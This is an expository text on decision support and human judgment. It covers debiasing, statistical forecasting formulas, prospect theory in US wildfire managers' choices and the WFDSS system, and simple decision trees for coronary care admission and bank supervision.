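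These were tests of bias, and someone can do well on a test without deciding better at work. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, researchers describe a later experiment on the same kind of training, which used a business case about whether a team should go ahead with a race. Going ahead was the inferior answer, and trained participants gave fewer arguments for it in their written justifications. The researchers considered whether training makes people overcorrect, but they report that participants had not simply learned to distrust every first impression. This is the best sign here that training carries over to a new problem, though a written case differs from a decision with real money at stake.

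A designer can also present the same data in another form, without trying to change how the user reasons. Suppose 2% of a bank's borrowers will default, and a warning system flags 80% of those who will default and 10% of those who won't. Many people conclude that a flagged borrower will probably default. The answer is easier to see in counts. Of 1,000 borrowers, 20 will default and 16 of them are flagged, but so are 98 of the 980 who will repay. Only 16 of the 114 flagged borrowers, or 14%, will default. In experiments that Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage published in 1995, changing problems like this from percentages to counts raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 46%. The change takes almost no effort, but it helps only if someone already has the right figures.

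Asking people why an anchor might be wrong can reduce its influence by prompting them to think beyond the facts that agree with it, which the anchor itself brings to mind. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested this in 2000 by asking car experts to estimate the value of a used car after hearing a high or a low price. The price affected the estimates much less when the experimenters also asked for reasons why that price might be wrong. A decision-support system can require users to enter an argument against a forecast before it accepts the figure, though users in a hurry may type anything to get past this step.

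The forecasting aid with the longest record replaces part of the judgment with a formula. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, recalled that the psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed the evidence 25 years earlier. Properly fitted linear models did better than skilled people's intuition at predicting numerical outcomes from numerical information, such as graduate students' later ratings from their test scores and grades. Meehl (1993) gives an example from public administration, in which interviewers in Pennsylvania rated prisoners for the parole board. The highest correlation between any of their ratings and what happened later was 0.06. A formula with three variables reached 0.22, which still accounts for only about 5% of the variance. Parole outcomes are therefore very hard to predict, and a memorable past prisoner would be a poor guide to the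 next one.

The formula does not have to be sophisticated. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, a review for the US Defense Department's research agency, describes bootstrapping, in which an expert judges a set of trial cases, an analyst finds the weights that best reproduce those judgments, and the resulting formula replaces the expert. The formula can predict better than the expert because it applies the same weights to every case. But this removes only the random part of the expert's error. If a loan officer always gives too much weight to a confident manner, the formula will too. To remove that bias, an analyst has to fit the weights to borrowers' actual repayment records.

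The review also describes a method that uses unit weights instead of fitted ones. The analyst puts all the variables on a common scale, gives each a weight of plus or minus one according to whether it helps or hurts, and adds them up. Under very general conditions, this predicts about as well as fitted weights. Dawes discusses how unit weights helped decide which bullet the Denver police should use.

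Most organizations let people adjust statistical forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* found that forecasters in the companies it studied adjusted an average of 75% of them. The figure was 91% at a food manufacturer but only about 8% at a retailer, where four people had to make more than 26,000 forecasts every week. Some adjustment is worthwhile. According to a Boston Fed article, economic forecasting models are less accurate without economists' adjustments, but even highly imperfect models beat unsystematic intuition. Hoch and Robert Blattberg had reached a similar conclusion about sales forecasts in 1990 and recommended a simple average of the model's forecast and the manager's.

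Software can reduce a bias without taking over the judgment. *Improving Decision Making by Means of a Marketing Decision Support System* reports an experiment in which people who used a decision support system made better marketing decisions and anchored less, because the system helped them identify the variables that mattered and base their decisions on them.

A formula, with some room for adjustment, is the best-supported remedy for forecasts that an organization makes repeatedly and can later check. It can't help much with a decision that has no close precedent, where training and considering contrary reasons are more useful. TNO (2022), a Dutch research organization, warns that group sessions for countering bias may take considerable time and need an experienced facilitator. As a simpler first step, it suggests robust general rules, such as always starting with a thorough inquiry into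 the question.

### How much to build on behavioural economics

Arnott later argued that the whole field should make far more use of this research. In *Behavioral economics for decision support systems researchers* (2019), he and Shijia Gao call behavioural economics the dominant descriptive account of human decision-making. They identify its two foundations as the work on heuristics and biases and dual process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). These two foundations have produced prospect theory and practical methods such as nudging, which changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. Arnott and Gao complain that decision-support researchers have been slow to adopt recent advances, and that some projects still rely on older theories such as the phase model of decision-making.

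The complaint is partly fair. A designer can use Simon's phases of intelligence, design and choice to see where in a decision to offer help, but not to predict that a loan officer will stay too close to the last similar case. Knowing about biases doesn't replace the phases, however. San Jose's police officers needed a way to generate and inspect new beats, which a list of their probable errors would not have given them. Arnott and Gao also cite three Nobel prizes as a sign of the field's standing, but the prizes are little evidence of whether systems built on it lead to better decisions.

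Davis, Kulick and Egner (2005) give reasons for caution in *Implications of Modern Decision Science for Military Decision-Support Systems*, a review for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization. They contrast the research on biases with a newer literature on "naturalistic" decision-making, which studies experienced people at work. Researchers in this field emphasise the strengths of intuition and question whether debiasing is desirable at all. If a commander's rule of thumb is usually right, a system that makes the commander doubt it may do more harm than the occasional error would. Davis and colleagues recommend balancing "cold" analysis with presentation through stories, according to the decision, its environment and the person making it.

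Hoch and Schkade's results help to settle part of this disagreement. Matching to past cases works reasonably well when outcomes are highly predictable, and there is little to gain by discouraging it. When outcomes depend heavily on luck, a story about one past case can mislead even an experienced person, so the "cold" summary deserves more weight. These results do not cover every kind of intuition, since the expertise that naturalistic researchers study may involve much more than recalling a single case.

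The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It recommends that people combine both systems of thinking and, before they trust an intuition, ask whether the situation is new or unusually complex, whether a strong emotion is guiding them, and how bad a mistake would be. A forecaster could also ask how well anyone has predicted similar outcomes before.

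In a separate paper, Kulick warned that decision-support systems can mitigate some biases but often introduce others. A loan officer who sees a linear model's forecast first may anchor on it even when there is good reason to depart from it. The designer could have the officer enter an estimate before seeing the model's. The bank could then average the two separate forecasts and keep a record of both to check when the loan comes due.

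## Wildfire decisions by US land managers

A federal land manager facing a spreading wildfire must choose a strategy and document it within hours, and may never find out whether another strategy would have worked better. By contrast, a bank can check a loan officer's forecasts because it eventually learns whether a borrower repaid.

In the US Forest Service, this manager is usually a district ranger or forest supervisor. Few fires grow large enough to need their own strategy. *A Real-Time Risk Assessment Tool Supporting Wildland Fire Decisionmaking* (Calkin, Thompson and colleagues, 2011) reports that crews put out about 98% of ignitions between 1970 and 2002 before they reached 300 acres. The fires that escaped accounted for over 97% of the burned area. For an escaped fire, the manager sets a general strategy and an incident management team works out the tactics.

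More crews and aircraft may save houses, but they also put more firefighters in danger. Fire benefits many forests, partly by burning fuel that would feed a worse fire later, so sometimes the best strategy is to monitor a fire rather than fight it. Cost also matters, since fire management grew from about 20% of the Forest Service's budget before 2000 to 43% by the end of the decade.

Managers also have to think about blame. *Risk Preferences in Strategic Wildfire Decision Making* (Wibbenmeyer, Hand and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research in which fire managers expected little support from their agency, and possibly personal liability, if their strategy failed. Emergency funds often pay for fighting a fire, so managers have less reason to limit costs.

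### How fire commanders choose quickly

In the mid-1980s, the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced commanders of city fire crews about difficult incidents. In roughly four-fifths of the 156 decisions the researchers examined, the commanders did not compare options. They recognised the kind of situation they were in, thought of one thing to do and did it if it seemed likely to work. The researchers had expected commanders in a hurry to compare only two options.

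*Wildland Fire Management Decision Making* (Zimmerman, 2012) applies Klein's model of recognition-primed decision-making to wildfires. When a situation looks familiar, a manager quickly knows which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what will probably happen next and how people usually respond. If the situation is unfamiliar, or something unexpected happens, the manager has to spend more time diagnosing it. When it isn't obvious that the usual response will work, the manager imagines carrying it out and adjusts or replaces it if the imagined version goes wrong.

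Suppose a ranger hears that a fire is climbing a dry slope toward a ridge road. It resembles an earlier fire that crews stopped at a road, so the ranger considers doing the same. The ranger then imagines the afternoon wind blowing embers across the road, and adds a crew to the plan to put out new fires on the far side. But that crew's only way out would be through the smoke. The ranger can't solve this problem, and so gives up on stopping the fire at the road and considers the next idea, a longer fireline along the river.

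This is close to Simon's satisficing, but Klein added an account of where the options come from. An experienced person's first idea is often good, so stopping early does little harm. Klein's work helped start the naturalistic research that Davis and colleagues contrasted with research on biases.

The interviews are limited evidence. Commanders may have forgotten options they considered for a second or two, and describing how they chose doesn't show that they chose well. They were also mostly making decisions at the scene of a building fire, while a forest supervisor may be planning for the next two weeks from an office.

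Zimmerman expects managers to rely on recognition when they are experienced, time is short, conditions keep changing and goals are unclear. He expects them to compare options when they have to justify the decision, settle conflicting priorities or make sense of complex information. A large wildfire has nearly all of these features at once.

### Prospect theory

The ranger in the example never estimated the risk from the embers as a probability. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people choose between risks when they know the odds. It differs from expected utility theory in three main ways.

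People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Suppose a fire threatens 30 homes and crews can save 10. A manager who compares the outcome with all 30 homes standing sees a loss of 20, while one who expected to lose them all sees a gain of 10.

Second, losses count for more than equal gains. The 1992 version gives the value of a change *x* as

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

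The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 makes a burned house weigh more than twice as much as a forest benefit the manager would otherwise consider equally large. The exponent of 0.88 means each further loss counts a little less than the one before.

Third, people replace probabilities with decision weights. For losses, the weight of a probability *p* is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

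For a 1% chance, p^0.69 is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, which raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.040, so a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%.

| Chance of the loss | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 4% | 17% | 29% | 45% | 63% | 77% | 95% |

People give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, and the weights change slowly in between. These figures are typical values from 25 graduate students choosing between money gambles, so they illustrate the pattern but do not measure how fire managers weigh chances.

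Suppose a manager can spend $1 million to put out a fire for certain, or watch it and accept a 1% chance of $50 million in damage. The expected damage is only $500,000, so watching is cheaper on average. But in prospect theory, the 1% chance feels as bad as a certain loss of about $1.28 million, so the manager pays to put out the fire.

The same formulas imply gambling when a loss is likely. Suppose crews can retreat to a safer line and give up $40 million of property, or make a stand that has a 90% chance of failing and losing $50 million. Retreating is better on average, because the stand has an expected loss of $45 million. But the stand feels only as bad as a certain loss of about $37 million, so the manager makes it. (This leaves out the danger to the crews, which is a further reason to retreat.)

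In *Managing wildfire events*, Wilson, Winter and colleagues (2011) studied the choices of 206 Forest Service staff with authority over wildfires. They chose a safe option more often when the researchers described the consequences as gains, as prospect theory predicts. They also preferred to reduce short-term risk even if this increased long-term risk, because they believed they could control the future risk. They chose suppression more often if it was their usual response.

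### Two experiments with fire managers

Wibbenmeyer and colleagues studied whether managers choose strategies that minimise expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Starting in March 2009, they emailed 2,054 federal fire managers and received 583 completed questionnaires. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had at least 20 years of experience.

Each manager read three wildfire scenarios and, for each one, made four choices among three strategies. The scenarios put either 5 or 30 homes at risk, along with a valued watershed that could burn at moderate or high severity. If nobody fought the fire, it had a 25% or 75% chance of reaching the homes and a 25% or 75% chance of reaching the watershed. The strategies differed in what they protected, their chance of success (50%, 75% or 90%), the fire's duration, the time crews would spend in the air and on the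 ground, and the cost ($200,000 to $15 million). The researchers asked managers to choose the strategy that best met community, agency and political expectations and followed federal policy, so the answers reflect some of the pressure managers feel at work.

The managers considered risk, but not in proportion to its size. In the researchers' fitted model, they gave thirty homes only about 1.27 times the weight of five, although thirty is six times as many. They also made little use of the chance that the fire would arrive. The model gives a 25% chance a weight of about 34% and a 75% chance a weight of about 46%, so tripling the chance increased its weight by only about a third.

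Managers responded more to a strategy's chance of success than to the chance of the fire arriving. The researchers suggest that this is because people ignore what all their options have in common, and the chance of the fire arriving was the same for every strategy in a scenario. For homes, a fall in the chance of success from 75% to 50% mattered disproportionately more than a fall from 90% to 75%. This is the reverse of the usual laboratory pattern, in which people respond most to changes near certainty. Oddly, in some answers about the watershed, managers seemed to prefer strategies with a 50% chance of success to those with a 75% chance.

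Managers may therefore send too many crews and aircraft to fires that threaten little. The questionnaire did not include probabilities close to zero or one, so it could not test the 1% case. A manager who accepts a higher expected loss is also not necessarily wrong, because the public may want extra protection against disasters too.

*Risk preferences, probability weighting, and strategy tradeoffs in wildfire management* (Hand, Wibbenmeyer and colleagues, 2015) reported an experiment with more extreme odds. Managers chose between a safe and a risky strategy, each with a good and a bad possible outcome. The outcomes differed in suppression cost, property damage and danger to aircrews. *Identifying risk preferences among wildfire managers* (Hand, Calkin and Thompson, 2014) describes what appears to be the same survey, conducted in 2012, and analyzes answers from 1,027 respondents. The safe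 strategy was to contain the fire, and the risky one was to monitor it with few resources. The chance of a good outcome ranged from 70% to 99.5%.

Their model divided the managers into two groups by how strongly they distorted probabilities. A choice from the experiment shows how much this matters. Containing the fire leads to 50 hours of flying, $600,000 in damage and $300,000 in costs if it goes well, or 75 hours, $1.25 million and $500,000 if it goes badly. Monitoring leads to 10 hours, $700,000 and $25,000 if it goes well, or 300 hours, $3 million and $2 million if it goes badly. The table averages the outcomes using the stated 2% chance of a bad outcome, then the weight that the model implies for each group. (It leaves out the managers' separate dislike of risk.)

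| Weight on the bad outcome | Flying hours, contain | Flying hours, monitor | Damage and cost, contain | Damage and cost, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as stated | 51 | 16 | $917,000 | $810,500 |
| 6%, milder group | 52 | 28 | $953,000 | $992,000 |
| 41%, extreme group | 60 | 128 | $1.25 million | $2.47 million |

Monitoring is better on both measures at the stated odds, but it looks far worse on both to someone in the extreme group. This group barely distinguished between probabilities. The same formula gives a bad outcome a weight of 34% when its chance is 0.5% and 57% when its chance is 30%, so a sixtyfold difference in risk becomes a less than twofold difference in weight.

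Half of the managers were shown the danger to aircrews as flying hours, and the other half as expected deaths per 1,000 fires. In the group shown hours, choices that minimised expected loss would have led to 2.6 deaths per 1,000 fires. The managers' modelled choices led to between 3.6 and 4.1, depending on their education, and also to more damage and higher costs. In the group shown deaths, minimising expected loss would have led to 2.7 deaths per 1,000 fires, and the managers' modelled choices led to between 3.1 and 3.3. Expressing the danger as deaths therefore seems to have made managers choose more safely for aircrews, though the 2015 paper found that it also made them distort probabilities more.

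Managers with a university degree were more likely to be in the milder group, but the researchers could not tell whether education was the cause. Both experiments used hypothetical fires.

### From comparing strategies to documenting one

Federal agencies have required managers to analyse and document their wildfire decisions since around 1980. For fires they wanted to suppress, managers long used the Wildland Fire Situation Analysis (WFSA). *The evolution of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS)* (Noonan-Wright, Sexton and Burgard, 2014) describes the later form of WFSA as a desktop program that used expert opinions to analyse a decision tree, a diagram of the options and their possible outcomes.

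In an invented example, a manager might compare attacking a fire at its edge with building a line further back. Attacking costs $2 million and has a 60% chance of working. The line costs $4 million and has a 90% chance. Failure adds $10 million in either case. The expected costs are $6 million for the attack and $5 million for the line, so the manager builds the line. But the attack would have the lower expected cost if its chance of working were above 70%, and the 60% figure is only an expert's opinion. The wind may also have changed the attack's chance of working by the time the expert gives that opinion.

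Zimmerman, who led the development of the replacement, thought WFSA combined the two ways of deciding badly. Managers had to use it to compare options when they had the least time, the most uncertainty and poorly defined goals, and the calculations could not keep up with the fire. Noonan-Wright and colleagues, who worked in the same Forest Service programme, call WFSA "very simple". Both descriptions may be right, since simple software can still need estimates that are hard to produce.

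The agencies also had separate procedures for fires allowed to burn for ecological benefit and for long-lasting fires. This duplicated work, and none of the procedures kept up with improvements in fire modelling and digital maps. In 2009, the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) replaced them all. According to Calkin and colleagues, having one system made it possible to change federal policy so that managers could consider the benefits of any wildfire.

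WFDSS is a website that takes a manager through seven steps:

1. Record where the fire is, its size and who is responsible for it.
2. Assess the situation with maps and, if needed, fire models.
3. Set objectives for this fire, starting from those in the land's existing plans, which the system fills in.
4. Draw up a course of action, with its costs and resources.
5. Check that the course of action can meet the objectives and fits the plans.
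6. Record the decision and the reasons for it, and sign it.
7. Review the decision at set intervals.

A manager can now develop a single course of action without comparing it with others. If it fails the check in step five, the manager goes back and develops a new one. The commanders Klein studied worked in a similar way, but here a written check replaces some of the imagining. Calkin and colleagues write that WFDSS avoids a "normative approach" by leaving managers to evaluate the possible courses of action. That is a sensible response to the problems with WFSA, but it also removes the step that forced managers to consider a second strategy.

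### Showing the odds on a map

Weather forecasts for a particular site are accurate for only one to three days, but a large fire can burn for weeks. A model called Fire Spread Probability (FSPro) therefore simulates the fire under thousands of possible weather sequences, which it generates from a local weather station's records. It divides the landscape into small cells and counts how often each one burns. If a cell burns in 600 of 3,000 simulations, its burn probability is 20%. On a map, the results usually form rings around the fire, with lower probabilities further out.

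A second program then overlays homes, power lines, pipelines, campgrounds, wildlife habitat and other things people value. For the Colby Fire in California in 2007, it listed 264 structures, all in the zone with a 1% to 5% chance of burning. If nobody fought the fire, it would reach between 3 and 13 of them on average. A manager who weighted those chances as the students in the 1992 study did would act as if the number were between 10 and 29.

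The experiments suggest that managers may get little from the probability rings. Wibbenmeyer and colleagues based their scenarios on these maps, and their respondents hardly distinguished the 25% ring from the 75% ring. A designer could show the expected number of homes next to the map, or let the manager compare several fires with different odds, so that the probability varies between the options on the screen. None of these studies tested either idea.

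The maps also cover some values better than others. The system has fairly consistent national data on buildings and power lines, but its data on natural resources vary from place to place. It shows habitat in acres but doesn't estimate whether fire would harm or improve it. Calkin and colleagues warn that without good natural-resource data, managers may prioritise fires near houses and overlook important ecological values elsewhere.

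### How managers use the system

Managers use WFDSS, as policy requires. In 2013, they logged in about 1.8 times for every federal wildfire, slightly more than in earlier years, and fire modelling had become more common. But Noonan-Wright and colleagues also report that some managers use the system only to document decisions made elsewhere.

In *Exploring adoption of the wildland fire decision support system*, Noble and Paveglio (2020) interviewed Forest Service fire managers and found that they liked many parts of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) but saw it mainly as a way to document decisions. What crews did on the ground could be disconnected from the decision in the system. Managers blamed the timing of its outputs, its complexity and the way the agency had introduced it. In *Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS)*, Fillmore and Paveglio (2023) interviewed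 46 users in the Forest Service's Southwestern Region and found that they also valued the system for sharing information and recording the reasons for their decisions.

Klein's model predicts this. If a manager recognises a situation and has a plan within minutes, a seven-step website will come too late to affect the first choice. Writing down the reasons afterwards can still help the next team learn the plan, may reveal a flaw in it, and protects the manager if things go wrong. But the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the choice, so researchers can't safely use the archive to learn how managers decide. The interviews don't show how often managers decide before the analysis. Comparing the time of the first orders to crews with the time of the first analysis would give a better idea.

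Some managers also draw too small a planning area, which is the land that a fire might burn while the decision is in force. Noonan-Wright and colleagues found that 16% of the fires with a decision since 2010 had needed two or more planning areas. They attributed this to a tendency to dismiss large but unlikely fire runs. The figure does not prove that managers made mistakes, because even a well-chosen area that should contain 90% of fires will be too small for the other 10%.

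Managers in the field may give small chances too little weight, whereas under prospect theory people give them too much. The difference may come from how people learn the odds. In experiments that Ralph Hertwig and colleagues published in 2004, people who read the odds of a rare event tended to overweight it, but people who learned the odds from their own samples tended to underweight it. A manager who has handled 30 fires, each with a 1% chance of an extreme run, has a 74% chance of never having seen one. Showing such managers the FSPro map could correct their neglect of extreme runs or make them too cautious.

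It is still unclear whether WFDSS leads to better decisions. Calkin and colleagues admit that its value is hard to measure because nobody can see how the same fires would have gone without it. A later review, *Wildfire decision support tools*, notes that researchers have studied what helps and hinders the use of such tools much more than whether the tools improve decisions.

### The 2025 replacement

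The agencies replaced the original software in March 2025. Wildland Fire Management RD&A's *WFDSS Next Gen Released March 2025* (2025) describes a system built around maps and live data, with changes based on user feedback going back to 2007. The system automatically lists the things of value in a planning area, and managers can rate a fire's risk without leaving the map.

The first version let only one person approve a decision, although several agencies may share responsibility for a fire, and it didn't notify that person when a decision was ready. Managers in Alaska published a draft, emailed it to the other approvers and pasted screenshots of their replies into the final document. An update in September 2025 let several people approve a decision and automated the check for missing sections.

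Further improvement will be slow. According to the WFDSS website (2025), the team had failed to secure money for continued development and would lose 80% of its development staff in fiscal 2026. The remaining staff would fix faults and work on existing features where possible, but add no new ones. According to a later notice on the site, incidents created between roughly August 2025 and August 2026 would not open because of a broken data connection. The notice mentions only the training copy of the system by name, so it may not apply to real fires. The cuts are a particular problem for WFDSS because its users complained about complexity and delays, and fixing these takes the kind of repeated revision that Keen thought decision-support systems depended on.

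### When to trust a fire manager's intuition

Klein admired experts' intuition, while Kahneman had spent decades documenting its errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough that cues a person can notice are reliably related to what happens next, and the person has learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

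An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players don't know the next card, but the odds are stable and they can learn them. Kahneman and Klein thought that even experienced stock-pickers and long-range political forecasters lacked such regularities to learn from. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel equally sure whether or not they have had a chance to learn.

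In large wildfires, how much weight intuition deserves depends on the part of the decision. Fire behavior over the next hour depends on slope, fuel and wind, and a crew leader soon sees whether a prediction was right. When a leader who has worked many fires senses that a slope is about to become dangerous, that judgment deserves to be taken seriously, even if the leader gives no reason.

The strategy for the next two weeks meets both conditions much less well. It depends on weather that nobody can forecast that far ahead, and managers get little practice. A ranger with ten ignitions a year, 2% of which escape, will manage about four escaped fires in 20 years. The feedback is also poor. If crews attack hard and the fire stops, the ranger can't tell whether the crews or a change in the weather stopped it. If putting the fire out leaves fuel for a worse one, the worse fire may come decades later,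 when someone else is in charge. But if a house burns because the ranger held back, it makes the news the same day, so managers learn from their clearest feedback to suppress fires.

Wibbenmeyer and colleagues found that managers who had handled more fires did not have significantly different attitudes to risk. Wilson and colleagues found that more experienced managers were less inclined to postpone risk, which is an improvement, but more inclined to keep choosing suppression if they usually did.

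WFDSS could supply some of the missing feedback. Researchers can model fairly well where a fire will spread, but they know much less about how often a strategy succeeds. Managers could record their estimate of the chance that a strategy will keep the fire inside the planning area, and after a few hundred fires the agencies could see how often the strategies rated at 90% had worked. The agencies would learn little from estimates that managers entered after they knew the result.

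## Simple decision trees in a hospital and in bank supervision

Hospitals get much clearer feedback than fire managers do, since they learn within days whether a patient with chest pain was having a heart attack. Researchers can therefore check both doctors' rules of thumb and a formula against what happened, and compare the results. Gerd Gigerenzer, the German psychologist who criticised the research on biases, expects simple rules to do well in many such comparisons. He considers a heuristic rational to the extent that it fits the environment where people use it, and calls this fit ecological rationality.

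In the effort-accuracy account, people who take a shortcut usually give up some accuracy to save work. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that using less information, computation and time can instead make judgments more accurate.

The take-the-best heuristic compares two options on the most informative cue that separates them and ignores the rest. How well it works depends on the environment. Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, name two regularities it relies on: the cues people look up first matter more than later ones, and they help to predict what the later ones would show. Someone who compares two banks by their capital alone loses little accuracy if capital matters far more than the other cues, or if banks with plenty of capital also tend to have safe funding. Ignoring three of four cues reduces accuracy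 much more when the cues are equally important and often disagree.

### Why a better fit to the past can mean worse predictions

Statisticians split the average squared error of a rule's predictions into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Imagine fitting the same rule to many different samples of past cases. Bias is how far its predictions are off on average, variance is how much they change from sample to sample, and noise is luck that no rule can predict. (This is a statistical sense of "bias", and differs from the systematic errors of judgment that Kahneman and Tversky studied.)

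Suppose a hospital wants to forecast how many people will arrive with chest pain each weekday. In this invented example, the true averages are 12 on Mondays, 8 on Fridays and 10 on other weekdays, and daily arrivals vary randomly around them with a variance of 16. The hospital's manager doesn't know this and has only two weeks of records. A simple rule predicts the average of all ten recorded days, whatever the day. A detailed rule has a variable for each weekday and predicts that day's recorded average. The table shows the expected squared error of each rule.

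| | Simple rule | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the past two weeks | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Bias² | 1.6 | 0 |
| Variance | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Noise | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Error on a new week | 19.2 | 24.0 |

The detailed rule fits the past twice as well because each of its averages comes from two days and reflects their chance variation. That variation won't repeat, so the detailed rule predicts a new week less accurately than the simple rule. The simple rule wrongly treats Mondays like Fridays, which adds 1.6 to its error, but its lower variance reduces the error by 6.4. With eight weeks of records the two rules would predict equally well, and with more the detailed rule would predict better.

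Investors face the same problem. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of portfolios of 25 assets, in which complex methods beat an equal split only when they had more than 3,000 months of data. Even Markowitz, who developed the theory of balancing risk and return across a portfolio, split his own retirement savings equally. This weakens the case for the normative model that Gerrity wanted his portfolio managers to move toward, at least if they had to estimate every return and correlation from past prices.

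Simple rules are often only slightly more accurate than complex ones. In the 1990s, Gigerenzer and his colleagues published tests on 20 data sets in which take-the-best predicted 71% of new comparisons correctly, equal weights 69% and multiple regression 68%. A rule that does about as well while ignoring most of the data is still useful to someone who has to decide at a bedside.

### One question at a time

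A fast-and-frugal tree is a heuristic for sorting cases into two groups by asking a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. At every question except the last, one answer settles the case and the other leads to the next question; at the last, either answer settles it. The conjunctive strategy for judging a bus company works this way, since the first score below its cutoff leads to rejection.

The designer chooses which answer to each question leads to an exit, and this choice trades misses against false alarms. Suppose a doctor asks three questions to decide whether a patient goes to a coronary care unit or an ordinary ward. The answer to each question is yes for 80% of patients having a heart attack and 30% of the others, and the answers are independent within each group. At the third question, yes sends the patient to the unit and no sends them to the ward. The table shows the results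 for 100 patients of each kind.

| Exit at question 1 | Exit at question 2 | Heart attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: unit | Yes: unit | 1 | 66 |
| Yes: unit | No: ward | 7 | 36 |
| No: ward | Yes: unit | 23 | 15 |
| No: ward | No: ward | 49 | 3 |

The questions and their order are the same in every row. A hospital that considers a missed heart attack much worse than a wasted bed should place the exits that send patients to the unit early in the tree.

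### Chest pain at a rural hospital

Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, studied residents (doctors in specialist training) who faced this trade-off at a 100-bed American hospital. The residents could place a patient with suspected acute heart disease in the coronary care unit or in a nursing bed with a heart monitor. In 1984 and 1985, they put 97 of 108 such patients in the unit, although only 24 of the 108 had had a heart attack.

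Green and Mehr wanted to test the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a formula that gives the probability of acute heart disease from seven yes-or-no findings. The findings are chest pain, chest pain as the main complaint, an earlier heart attack, past use of nitroglycerin for chest pain, and three kinds of change on an electrocardiogram (ECG). The residents received a pocket card with 54 probabilities, from 4% to 90%, so they only had to check the findings and look up the right one.

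Green described the instrument at a departmental conference in November 1987. The trial began the following July and ran for a year, with the researchers handing out the cards one week and taking them back the next.

| Period | Patients | Placed in the unit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985 | 108 | 90% |
| January to June 1988, after the conference | 50 | 56% |
| July 1988 to June 1989, weeks with cards | 30 | 57% |
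| July 1988 to June 1989, weeks without cards | 59 | 53% |
| July to December 1989, after the trial | 45 | 64% |

The cards made no visible difference, though a trial with 89 patients could have missed a fairly large one. Admissions to the unit had already dropped sharply before the residents had any cards. The residents also became better at telling who had a heart attack, since they sent fewer patients without one to the unit and were no more likely to miss patients with one.

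In interviews, the residents could not recall the probabilities but accurately remembered the seven findings, even months later. Green and Mehr concluded that learning about the instrument had probably taught the residents what to look at. The instrument's developers had picked the seven findings from 57 candidates because they predicted best, whereas doctors often pay attention to findings that predict little.

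To see whether a doctor could do this well without probabilities, Green and Mehr tried two simple rules on the patients' records. One sends a patient to the unit if more than two of the seven findings are present. The other amounts to a three-question tree:

1. Has the ST segment, a part of the ECG trace, changed? If so, choose the unit.
2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If not, choose the nursing bed.
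3. Is any other finding present? If so, choose the unit, and otherwise the nursing bed.

Both rules separated heart attacks from other cases about as well as the instrument and the residents did. The researchers never gave the residents a tree, and nobody knows what rule the residents followed, so the study did not test whether using a tree improves doctors' decisions. Later accounts can suggest that it did. Aikman and colleagues, for example, cite the study for the claim that doctors can improve their decisions by using such trees.

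The tree also ranks some patients differently from the card, so it isn't just a shortened version of it. A patient whose only finding is a changed ST segment has at most a 17% probability of acute ischemic heart disease according to the card, but the tree sends that patient to the unit. A patient whose only finding is chest pain as the main complaint has a 19% probability, but the tree assigns a nursing bed. The tree may still do as well overall because Green and Mehr scored the rules on heart attacks, while the card estimates the chance of any acute ischemic heart disease.

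Something other than the conference could have caused the drop. More than two years passed between the first two periods, and the residents changed. Colleagues also often commented on unnecessary placements at departmental meetings. But private doctors at the same hospital kept using the unit about as much as the residents had at first, which is evidence against a general trend. In an editorial on the study, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen (1997) questioned whether the intervention was really simple, since the group was small and Green and Mehr could give informal feedback for months. A hospital that just emails the tree to its doctors might see less change.

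### A tree for finding vulnerable banks

Bank supervisors have far fewer cases to learn from, because large banks rarely fail. Aikman and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Bank of England, first published their study in 2014. They collected data on 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all the world's banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By their count, 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. Few of the 42 technically defaulted, so the researchers had to judge how much government support amounted to failure.

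Their tree has four questions:

1. Is the bank's capital below 4.1% of its total assets? (This percentage is the leverage ratio.) If so, give it a red flag.
2. Is its stock-market value below 16.8% of its assets, weighted by risk? If so, give it a red flag.
3. Is its wholesale funding, which comes from financial institutions and markets and can vanish quickly, below about $177 billion? If so, give it a green flag.
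4. Are its loans more than about 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, give it a red flag, and otherwise a green one.

The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7% and gets a red flag at the first question. It would have looked safe on the second and fourth questions, and a regression, which weighs all the factors together, might have let those strengths offset its thin capital. The American bank Wachovia passes the first two questions, has too much wholesale funding to pass the third, and gets a green flag at the fourth. The bank failed partly because of its subprime mortgages, which none of the questions covers.

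| Rule | Failed banks flagged | Surviving banks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 74% | 35% |
| Four-question tree | 82% | 50% |
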